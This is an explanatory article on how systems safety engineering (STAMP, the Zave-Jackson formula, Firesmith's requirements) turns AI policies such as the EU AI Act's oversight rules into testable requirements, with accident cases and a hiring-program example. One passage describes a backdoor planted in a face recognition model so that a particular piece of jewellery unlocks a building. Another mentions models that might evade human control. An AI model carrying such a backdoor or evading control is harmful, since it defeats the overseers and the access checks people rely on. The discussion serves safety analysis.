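# Turning AI safety policies into engineering requirements: what systems safety engineering contributes

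## What a safety policy says and what an engineer needs

Systems safety engineering, or system safety, is the discipline of finding and controlling hazards across a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it. It began with American missiles and spacecraft in the 1950s and 1960s. Its best-known theorist is Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence because lawmakers and companies write safety policies in broad terms, but the engineers who have to comply need requirements they can build to and test.

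A safety policy is a high-level statement of what someone must protect or prevent, found in a law, a standard or a company framework. In a typical example, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems that can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use (European Commission, *Article 14*).

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and one of its engineers has to meet a policy's requirement for human oversight. The engineer needs to know whether the reviewer will be the recruiter who opens the list, the recruiter's manager, or someone at the company that made the program. The engineer also needs to know what the reviewer will see, since a score alone gives them almost no basis for disagreeing. The reviewer must be able to step in before the rejection letters go out, and someone must eventually check that the oversight works.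 An inspector could count how often reviewers overturn a ranking, but would expect a low count both from an excellent program and from reviewers who have stopped reading.

Further down, the article lists what the overseers must be able to do. They should understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, override it where necessary, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The list helps a little, since an engineer can build a stop button and a tester can press it. But it gives no measure of understanding or of correct interpretation, and all of it applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

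In contrast, one paragraph of the same article bars an organisation from acting on a remote biometric identification match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it (with an exemption where EU or national law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum). An auditor can check the log for two names and test whether the software will proceed with only one. But someone still has to define "competence", and two names do not prove that two people looked at the match. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, repeats a warning from the researchers Kak and Green that human oversight can turn into rubber-stamping, with front-line operators blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

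### From a goal to a requirement

Requirements engineers faced this problem long before AI. *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* (Firesmith, 2006) gives "The system shall be safe" as an example of a bad requirement, since it doesn't specify how safe the system must be or in what way. Firesmith classes such statements as goals. Stakeholders may want them met, but nobody can verify them, and projects go wrong when they record them as verifiable requirements. Firesmith uses "policy" only for decisions about process, such as giving all users safety training. AI laws and company frameworks contain both goals and process decisions, and "policy" in AI governance usually covers both.

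A requirement is a statement of what a system, person or organisation must do, precise enough that someone can check whether they do it. In Firesmith's model example, a subway train under normal operating conditions must not move with a door open more often than once in 10,000 trips on average. This requirement has a condition (normal operation, which excludes maintenance and fires), a criterion (moving with a door open) and a threshold. It still needs definitions of "move", "door" and "open". Firesmith defines a "trip" as an intentional move from one station to the next. Requirement writers often leave out the threshold because it is hard to set. Without it, a designer cannot tell whether a design is good enough, and a tester does not know when to stop.

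For the hiring program, such a requirement could be that when the program places an applicant in the bottom half of its list, the employer's software must not send a rejection until a named reviewer has opened the application and confirmed the decision. A tester could check in an afternoon whether the software does this, but whether the requirement provides effective oversight is a separate question. Engineers call the first check verification, which establishes whether they built the system as specified, and the second validation, which establishes whether they specified the right thing.

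A system can pass verification and still fail badly. The software researcher Michael Jackson noted in *The meaning of requirements* that the hardware may work and the software may satisfy its specification while the results are a disaster. Safety engineers often cite NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) recount it in their handbook on hazard analysis. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through very sensitive sensors on the landing legs. Those sensors also give a false signal when the legs unfold. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it into the software requirements, possibly because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the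 surface.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, holds that most losses involving software come from errors in the requirements, meaning wrong or incomplete assumptions about what the software should do, or situations that nobody provided for. Firesmith cites a 1995 count by the British Health and Safety Executive in which inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of 34 control-system incidents. This evidence points clearly enough to requirements as a common source of failure, but there is not much of it. The count is small and thirty years old, and Leveson bases her broader claim on her own earlier book and a 1992 paper.

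### The world, the machine and the requirement

In the 1990s Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked together at AT&T Bell Laboratories, gave an exact account of how a correct program can miss its purpose. They separate the machine, meaning the computer that engineers are going to program, from the environment, the part of the real world that matters to the project. A requirement, R, describes the environment as the customer would like it to be. A set of assumptions about the world, W, describes how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. A specification, S, describes what the machine does at the boundary between the two, and, in the phrasing of the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* for its software students, it has to be "directly implementable". Requirements engineering has succeeded when

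W, S ⊢ R

which reads: from the assumptions and the specification together, the requirement follows. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the relation as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but the turnstile's computer cannot detect that someone has entered or make anybody pay. It can only detect a coin in the slot and a push on the barrier, and send lock and unlock signals. A programmer therefore cannot yet implement the zoo's requirement as stated.

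The requirement R is that the number of entries so far, *e*, never exceeds the number of coins inserted, *c*. Coins and entries need not alternate, so a teacher can pay for a whole school group before anyone enters. W contains two facts about turnstiles. First, a visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one is through, so *e* never exceeds the number of pushes, *p*. Second, nobody can push a locked barrier. Jackson and Zave assert this second fact only for the case in which lock and unlock signals alternate, because they do not know what the mechanism does otherwise.

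Given those facts, S needs to mention only what the computer senses or commands. It requires the computer to keep the barrier locked whenever *p* equals *c*. The computer has time to lock it because the barrier must finish turning before anyone can push again. So *p* never exceeds *c*, which means *e* ≤ *p* ≤ *c*, and the requirement holds.

All of this depends on W. If a teenager vaults the barrier, someone has entered without a push, so R is false even though the program has no error. In these terms, verification checks the machine against S. Validation checks whether W is true, whether R is what people wanted, and whether R follows from W and S. Looking back on the work, Zave wrote that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

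The zoo's second requirement is that anyone who has paid should get in. No machine can meet this requirement if it is taken strictly, because other visitors may block the way, the police may have put up a cordon, or the person may change his mind and leave. Jackson and Zave therefore weaken it to one a machine can meet, that the turnstile itself will not keep a paying visitor out. The opening sentence of Article 14, on human oversight, has much the same form. A provider can build a system that does not prevent oversight, with a readable display and a working override, and can verify all of this, but whether oversight then takes place depends on W.

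For the hiring program, R might be that no qualified applicant loses a job through the program's mistake. S requires the program to hold each rejection until a reviewer confirms it. Deriving R from S means assuming that the reviewer reads the application, can recognise a mistake, and has the time and authority to act on it. These assumptions are about staffing, training and management, so a programmer cannot make them true. The engineer can either move some of them out of W and make them requirements on people and organisations, or admit that R does not follow.

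### Where systems safety came from

System safety was developed by engineers who had tried relying only on requirements for individual parts. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) recounts that nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system when American contractors were developing the Atlas and Titan intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. Each designer was responsible for the reliability of his own component, and problems at the interfaces between components went unnoticed. Within eighteen months of the Atlas F fleet entering service, four of its 71 missiles had blown up in their silos during testing. The air force was used to blaming accidents on pilot error, but it could not do so here because the missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management.

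The next missile, Minuteman, was the first weapon with a formal system safety programme written into its contract. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA hired Jerome Lederer to run safety, and he modelled much of the agency's programme on the air force's. Lederer saw system safety very broadly, and his 1968 list of what it covers includes the motivation of designers, relations between staff and management, the attitudes of top management, the effect of the legal system on accident investigations, and public sentiment.

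Nuclear power, civil aviation and the chemical industry developed other approaches to safety in the same decades. Leveson attributes the difference to how these industries changed their designs slowly and could learn from long experience, while missile and space engineers kept introducing unproven technology with little chance to test it. The people building today's AI systems are in a position closer to that of the missile and space engineers.

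Systems safety engineering separated safety from reliability. A valve's reliability is the probability that it will meet its specification for a given time under given conditions. An engineer can state this for the valve alone, but can't assess the valve's safety without knowing what it is connected to. Improving one property can also worsen the other. Shutting a system down makes it less reliable but may be the safest thing to do, and a tank built to withstand higher pressure will rupture less often but can do more damage when it does.

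### Safety as a control problem

For decades safety engineers explained accidents as chains of events, one failure setting off the next, and tried to prevent them by making parts stronger or putting barriers between events. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes what these chains miss. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed R into the flight computer. R was the code for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes the request or the keystroke, but Leveson lists seven explanations for how one led to the other, including the crew's haste, a mismatch between the paper chart and the computer's database, the lack of any warning on the display, the airline's training and the absence of an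 international standard. Each explanation is logically complete, but investigators who pick one will fix only the problem it identifies.

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as an emergent property. Safety arises from how the parts of a system interact, so nobody can find it by examining the parts separately. Leveson and Thomas give an example from Washington state, where a car rental company fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When drivers took the cars onto the region's ferries, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars, because the ferries were moving them with their engines off. The cars could not leave the boats until tow trucks came.

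If safety arises from interactions, something has to keep them within bounds, and STAMP treats accidents as failures of that control. For example, airlines left to themselves might all schedule arrivals at Heathrow for five in the afternoon, and air traffic control keeps the aircraft apart. Leveson and Thomas define controls broadly, to include interlocks, backup parts, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and workplace culture. Dobbe is similarly broad about AI, defining a sociotechnical AI system as a combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. More generally, a sociotechnical system is technology together with the people, organisations and rules that determine what it does in practice.

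STAMP and the methods built on it use a small set of terms, illustrated here with a chemical plant. A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders regard as unacceptable, such as the death of someone who lives near the plant. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. A release of toxic gas is a hazard even when the wind blows the gas away from the town, because the engineers can't control the wind but have some control over the release. A *system constraint* is a condition the system must meet to prevent a hazard, such as keeping the reactor pressure below a stated limit.

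A *controller* is a person, team, organisation or program that uses commands or decisions, called *control actions*, to change something else. An operator who opens a relief valve is a controller, as is software that opens it automatically and, less directly, a regulator who orders the plant to close. *Feedback* is information a controller receives about what it controls, such as a pressure reading. A controller's *process model* is its representation of what it controls, which in a program may be just a stored pressure value. Engineers usually call a person's process model a mental model.

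Many accidents result from a process model that does not match the facts. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, it touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not trip. This kept the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft on the ground, from deploying. The pilots were short of runway and assumed the reversers would work as they always had, so they commanded high engine power to stop sooner. That would have been the right command with the reversers deployed, but without them the power drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

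STAMP also changes what engineers mean by risk. Leveson defines it by how well the controls enforce the constraints, and distrusts probabilities calculated from the failure rates of parts. She argues that the numbers usually do not exist early in a design, and that calculations that leave out design errors and bad management encourage complacency. Anyone who had known enough about the Polar Lander's flaw to put a probability on it would have fixed the software. Firesmith wants a threshold in every safety requirement, but is mostly discussing different numbers from Leveson. Testers can check a threshold such as once in 10,000 trips by counting open doors on a running railway, whatever the cause. Leveson objects to predicting safety from the parts before the railway is built. The two do disagree about disasters too rare to count, because testers then have very little evidence for checking whether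 a threshold is met.

Dobbe draws on the same control theory for four conditions that any controller of an AI system must meet. The controller needs a goal, including the constraints it has to enforce, and must be able to affect the system, observe the system's state and model how the system behaves. A human controller needs a model of the AI as well as of the process the AI acts on. Article 14 addresses these conditions better than its opening sentence suggests. The stop button and the power to override are control actions, the provisions on monitoring and interpretation concern feedback, and the provision on capacities and limitations concerns the overseer's process model. Article 14 is weakest on the goal, because it requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights but does not specify which outcomes the recruiter must prevent.

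To turn a policy into tested requirements, stakeholders first name the losses they will not accept, and engineers work back from these to hazards and system constraints. The engineers then model who controls what, look for control actions that would break a constraint, and write requirements for software, staff and management that testers and auditors can check. Leveson's method for most of this work is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Throughout, engineers record which loss each requirement is meant to prevent and which test checks it. They also need to record their assumptions about the world, because accidents often happen when a later change breaks an assumption and makes a safe design unsafe, according to *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World*.

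## Why technical measures alone do not meet a safety policy

Engineers who must make an AI system comply with a policy can draw on two bodies of work. Machine learning researchers have developed ways to make a model more accurate, protect it against hostile inputs, make its outputs easier to explain, or even out its error rates between groups of people. Governments, standards bodies and companies have written risk-management frameworks and ethical principles. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) argue that neither is sufficient. The technical work improves one component, but social harms emerge from the whole system, over time and across populations. The frameworks are broader, but engineers find it hard to extract requirements from them.

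Jatho and colleagues, who work at the US Naval Postgraduate School, propose using systems safety engineering to connect safety policies to engineering requirements, and tried it on a drug-monitoring score and a face recognition system. They hold that model developers should still think about the whole system, because choices about data and training affect how it behaves. A choice that improves a familiar performance metric often conflicts with reducing social harm.

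A safety policy can fail even when the model passes every test its developers set. The tests may measure the wrong thing, components that work well individually may interact badly, people may change their behavior once the system is deployed, or someone may use the model for a different purpose.

### Metrics stand in for values

Developers train a model to minimise a loss function, which usually measures the gap between the model's predictions and the recorded answers. This is unrelated to losses in STAMP. Varshney (2016) noted in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that this gap is an abstract quantity and does not measure loss of life or of quality of life. The loss function can also reflect one party's interests. In lending, the usual loss function reflects the lender's interest in approving only people who will repay, whereas applicants want approval whatever their finances and society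 wants fair treatment for protected groups.

Many American hospitals use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program. Health records don't show how much care a person needs, so the developers had trained the program to predict how much each patient would cost. Sick people generally cost more, and the program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, without using race as an input. But because access to care is unequal, the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic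 illnesses than White patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Testing how accurately the program predicted costs could not have revealed this, because its cost predictions were accurate. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with separate evidence of how ill people were. They could then make a technical fix. When they retrained the model to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

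Choosing a better metric will not settle every such case. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "abstraction traps", which are mistakes researchers make when they treat fairness as a property of a model and leave out the society around it. One is the *formalism trap*, the assumption that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of a social concept. For example, a court cannot determine mathematically which definition of fairness to use for COMPAS, a criminal risk score. ProPublica journalists criticised the score because its error rates differed between racial groups, while the company that made it called it fair because its accuracy was equal across them.

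American regulators have a rule of thumb that flags a hiring test if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of another. A developer can easily program a check for that, but the check doesn't settle whether the test is lawful. The employer can argue that the test is job-related and necessary to the business, and the applicant can reply that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. A hiring program can stay above 80% without anyone having considered whether the test is necessary or whether a better alternative exists.

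### Sound parts can cause an accident

Jatho and colleagues adopt Leveson's view that an accident can happen without any component failing. For example, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The active unit and its backup had identical hardware and software, and engineers had reused their design from Ariane 4 almost unchanged.

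Part of that software aligned the unit while the rocket stood on the pad. On Ariane 4, engineers had let this part run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but they kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and a value related to that speed grew too large to convert from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The attempted conversion raised an error. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error, but protected only four to limit the load on the processor. They had reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

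The specification required a unit to report any such error and shut itself down. The backup unit did so first. The active unit, running the same program, followed within 72 milliseconds and sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, the rocket tilted more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and aerodynamic forces began to tear it apart.

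The hardware in both units was working when they switched off, and their supplier had followed the specification. The backup would have helped against a random hardware fault, but not against a design error that both units shared. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units against it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the problem. In Jackson and Zave's terms, an assumption about the world that held for Ariane 4 was false for Ariane 5.

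The Mars Polar Lander was most probably lost because its software mistook the unfolding of the legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The cause is not certain because the lander was not designed to transmit during its descent. According to the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the software accepted a touchdown signal if it lasted for two consecutive readings, and in tests the false signal usually lasted that long. With its engines off, the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

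Ariane is better evidence than the lander that reliable components do not make a safe system. People often cite the lander to show that a mission can fail even when every part works, but the JPL Special Review Board found that its software "was not properly implemented". The software began to act on touchdown signals when the lander reached 40 metres, and it should have ignored any signal from before then. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reported that a requirement to ignore those earlier signals existed but did not specifically describe the false signal from the legs, and that the designers failed to account for it. Ordinary testing might also have caught the fault. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the sensors had been wrongly wired in the test and that engineers did not repeat it with the right wiring. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts listed a premature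 touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them.

In many AI systems, a person decides how to act on the model's output. American courts use risk scores to help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and a developer may guarantee that the score, used with certain thresholds, keeps racial disparity below a stated percentage. Selbst and colleagues point out that judges follow such recommendations only some of the time. If judges depart from the score more often for one group than for another, the guarantee may not hold for their decisions about whom to jail. Leaving the judge out of the analysis is an example of the *framing trap*, the failure to model the whole system over which a criterion such as fairness has to hold.

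### People adapt to the system

Modelling the judge as part of the system helps only if the judge keeps behaving as before. A judge who once heard a probation officer's impressions now sees a calculated score first, and may defer to it because it looks rigorous or resist it as an intrusion by a private company. Over time, the score may also change what judges think sentencing is for. Punishment has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, and a score that measures how dangerous someone is can give one of them extra weight. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to foresee such changes the *ripple effect trap*. Dobbe describes how data can change too, as crime predictions can lead to more arrests in neighbourhoods that the police already patrol heavily, and those arrests are then used to train the next model.

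*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) uses accidents of this kind to criticise a much-cited list of technical safety problems. The list, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), sorts accidents by where in the technical design process something went wrong. Raji and Dobbe's short workshop paper, which first circulated in 2020, compares three of the listed problems with real cases.

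One problem in AI safety is safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial without doing harm. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the test driver, who should have stepped in, was looking at a phone. As a safeguard against inattention, Uber's managers could review drivers' behaviour afterwards, but they rarely did. American accident investigators linked such lapses to the company's inadequate safety culture. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden Autopilot at any moment, but he had come to rely on it and took no action when it failed to detect a truck crossing the road. Researchers have designed systems that a person can always interrupt, but being able to interrupt Autopilot could not help a driver who did not do so.

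Raji and Dobbe use a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson to illustrate a second problem on the list, how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money. A hospital in Houston invested $62 million in the adviser over five years. Privacy law prevented it from using patient records, so it drew on official guidelines and journal articles. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines after regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project ended before any doctor trusted the adviser enough to use it on real patients. On the third problem, harmful side effects, Raji and Dobbe object that developers may know about a side effect and accept it because the harm falls on someone else. Netflix, for instance, faced a lawsuit for exposing customers' private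 records in a contest to improve its recommendations.

These cases show that a list of technical problems omits causes that mattered in real accidents, but they can't show how common such causes are, because Raji and Dobbe picked a few cases that fitted their question. The technical causes are still important. A vision system that recognised the truck might have saved the Tesla driver even if he was paying little attention.

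### One model, several uses

The same model behaviour can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To be sure of preventing phishing, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails, including legitimate marketing. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

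The same dependence on context means that an unreliable model can be part of a safe system. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, observes that AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but crews can update them with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. Conversely, a highly accurate face recognition model can be part of a dangerous system, because a malicious owner can use it to reliably pick out the people they want to persecute.

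Programmers learn to value reusable code, which leads them into what Selbst and colleagues call the *portability trap*, the assumption that a solution built for one social setting will work in another. An employer might prefer a résumé screen that lets some unsuitable people through, since the interview will catch them, but a false positive from a court's risk score may keep someone in jail. Even two courts can differ enough that a tool designed for one does not suit the other. Their last trap, the *solutionism trap*, is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no new technology. Teams fall into it when they start from a model and work outwards, because they never reach the question of whether to build one.

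### The case for working on the model

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and hostile inputs. They also allow exceptions for some misuses, such as generating sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used and which developers should train a model to refuse to produce. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

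*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) makes a fuller case for research on the model. It calls for research on making models withstand unusual and hostile inputs (robustness), detecting hazards and hidden behaviour (monitoring), and making models safely pursue human values that are hard to specify (alignment). Some of the hazards it describes originate in the model. For example, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a face recognition model that controls entry to a building, so that it works normally until someone wears a particular piece of jewellery, and then lets that person in. A diagram of who controls what would show engineers that the model can open the door, but they would have to examine the model to find the backdoor.

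Controls around a model also depend on the quality of the model's outputs. A human overseer has to know when to trust the model and when to overrule it. If a model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, the overseer can concentrate on the doubtful cases. But models are often overconfident, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, which misleads the overseer. People also stop responding to automatic warnings that are usually false. For the hiring program, requiring a human to confirm each rejection will achieve little if the program is so erratic that the reviewer would have to redo the whole selection to find its mistakes.

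Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that established engineering methods will carry over to machine learning. They predict by analogy that software safety methods will not transfer, just as safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not transfer to software. Nobody writes the numerical weights that determine what a learned model does, and engineers can't divide the model into modules and check them one by one. The prediction is a stronger objection to methods that inspect code than to an analysis of who controls what, although that analysis still needs evidence of how the model will behave.

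### The dispute since 2025

Part of the disagreement comes from people assessing different things. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish "downstream" from "upstream" safety. Engineers assess downstream safety in a context of use, such as the roads, speed limits and weather a self-driving car will encounter. Upstream safety is the focus of researchers working on the most capable general-purpose models, who consider whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Such abilities are a concern in many uses, so it makes sense to look for them before anyone has chosen a particular use.

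Dobbe went further in a 2025 reply to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which 96 experts defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". He argues that this definition describes the reliability of a model's outputs. In his view, people can set safety goals only for a system in its context, and then translate those goals into requirements on the model. He calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and suggests that simpler, purpose-built models would suit many safety-critical settings better.

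Dobbe's argument establishes that if safety depends on context, nobody can certify a model as safe for every use. But a test of the model alone can still show that it is too dangerous for any use its owner has in mind. The case for model-level research shows that some requirements must apply to the model, but not that meeting them will satisfy the policy. Dobbe's own procedure, which works down from the system to the model, allows for such requirements.

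There is less agreement on how much the surrounding system can make up for a poor model. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025), a paper on software engineering, proposes accepting that a language model's outputs are unpredictable and unsafe, and adding a layer of conventional software to enforce the safety constraints. This can work where a program can check the constraint, for example that two named people have confirmed a match. It would not help with the phishing email, because the layer would lack the same context that the model lacks. *AI Safety* (2026) divides safety work between model-level failures, which lie in how a model interprets and pursues a goal, and system-level failures, which lie in the software, permissions, infrastructure and oversight through which it acts. A system that one team has assured, including its safeguards, may become a component in a larger one, so an engineer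 has to state the system's boundary before claiming that it is safe.

When a model changes after testing, the test results and any system-level analysis that relies on them may no longer hold. Engineers freeze aircraft software once it has passed certification, but a supplier may update a language model after another company has built on it, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that when agents can modify themselves, evidence about how they behave now does not certify what they will become. A requirement on the model therefore has to specify which version the test results cover and who must repeat the tests when the model changes.

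## How laws and standards leave the details to engineers

In European product law, legislators set out what a product must achieve, standards bodies describe technical ways to achieve it, companies turn these into internal procedures, and engineers write requirements for a particular product. Under the AI Act, legislators and standards bodies leave some of the decisions an engineer most needs, such as how often a system may be wrong, to the company that sells the system.

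The hiring program is a high-risk system because the Act lists recruitment among the uses it regulates most closely. The company that sells it is its *provider* and has duties on risk management (Article 9), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy and robustness (Article 15). An employer that uses it is a *deployer* and has fewer duties.

### What the Act decides

Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and take measures against them. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. These measures are sufficient when the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but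 the article does not specify who judges this or what level of risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. The Act therefore requires the kind of threshold Firesmith wants in every safety requirement, but the provider chooses the number.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. If a provider states that its system for rejecting job applicants is 90% accurate, an inspector can check that figure against test results, but would need another basis for deciding whether 90% is appropriate.

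Article 26 of the Act adds to Article 14's requirements on human oversight. It requires the employer, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This makes the employer legally responsible for meeting some of the staffing assumptions that the provider's engineers cannot guarantee. But Article 26 does not specify how many applications one reviewer may handle in a day, which probably affects the quality of the review more than the design of the screen does.

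### What a harmonised standard adds

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the Commission's request to support a law. Following one is voluntary, but a provider that does gains a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to show in another way that its system meets those requirements. For some biometric systems, following the standards also lets the provider assess itself instead of hiring an outside assessor, while the provider of a hiring program assesses itself whether or not it follows them.

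Publishing a standard does not by itself create the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law, then submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal.

The standards are late. The Commission requested them from the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The first to appear was EN 18286, which supports Article 17's requirement that providers have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. It gained its legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality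 management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. No standard for Articles 9, 14 or 15 had gained that effect by late October.

The risk management standard went out to national standards bodies as a draft in May 2026. A draft on human oversight followed in August, and the German standards institute, DIN, took comments on it until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The standards on accuracy and robustness are further behind, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both projects. Drafting may be further along than these dates suggest, because the committee has been rearranging its documents. The May draft on risk management still refers to a single standard for logging, transparency and human oversight, but by July a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), listed three.

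To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that delayed AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the consultation on the draft went well. Under this arrangement, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee deals with comments in the next version. An engineer may therefore have to build to a standard with known problems that won't be addressed until then.

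Legislators gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A hiring program on the market before 2 December 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and so do new copies of the same type and model. Engineers who retrain a model on new data will have to judge whether this is a significant change.

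### From the draft standard to the hiring program

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a provider much more structure than Article 9. Management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The provider then defines the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards and the scenarios in which they cause harm, estimates each risk from the probability and severity of the harm, plans tests, applies controls in order of preference, and evaluates what risk remains. After release, it collects information and acts on it. But the draft leaves the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, to the provider. Under its scope, providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

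Suppose the hiring company's managers decide that no more than 1% of qualified applicants may lose their chance through the program's mistakes. They assume in their procedure that reviewers catch half of these mistakes, so the engineers require the program to place no more than 2% of qualified applicants in the bottom half of its list. A tester can take 1,000 applications that experienced recruiters have rated as qualified, and fail the program if more than 20 land in the bottom half. This requirement is usable, and the managers and engineers have done what the draft asks, but another company could start from 5% and follow the draft equally well.

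Someone also needs to be responsible for the assumption about reviewers. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the human oversight draft covers mainly organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Unless the provider states the assumption, an employer could buy the program without learning that its safety depends on reviewers catching half the errors.

### How functional safety standards make the translation

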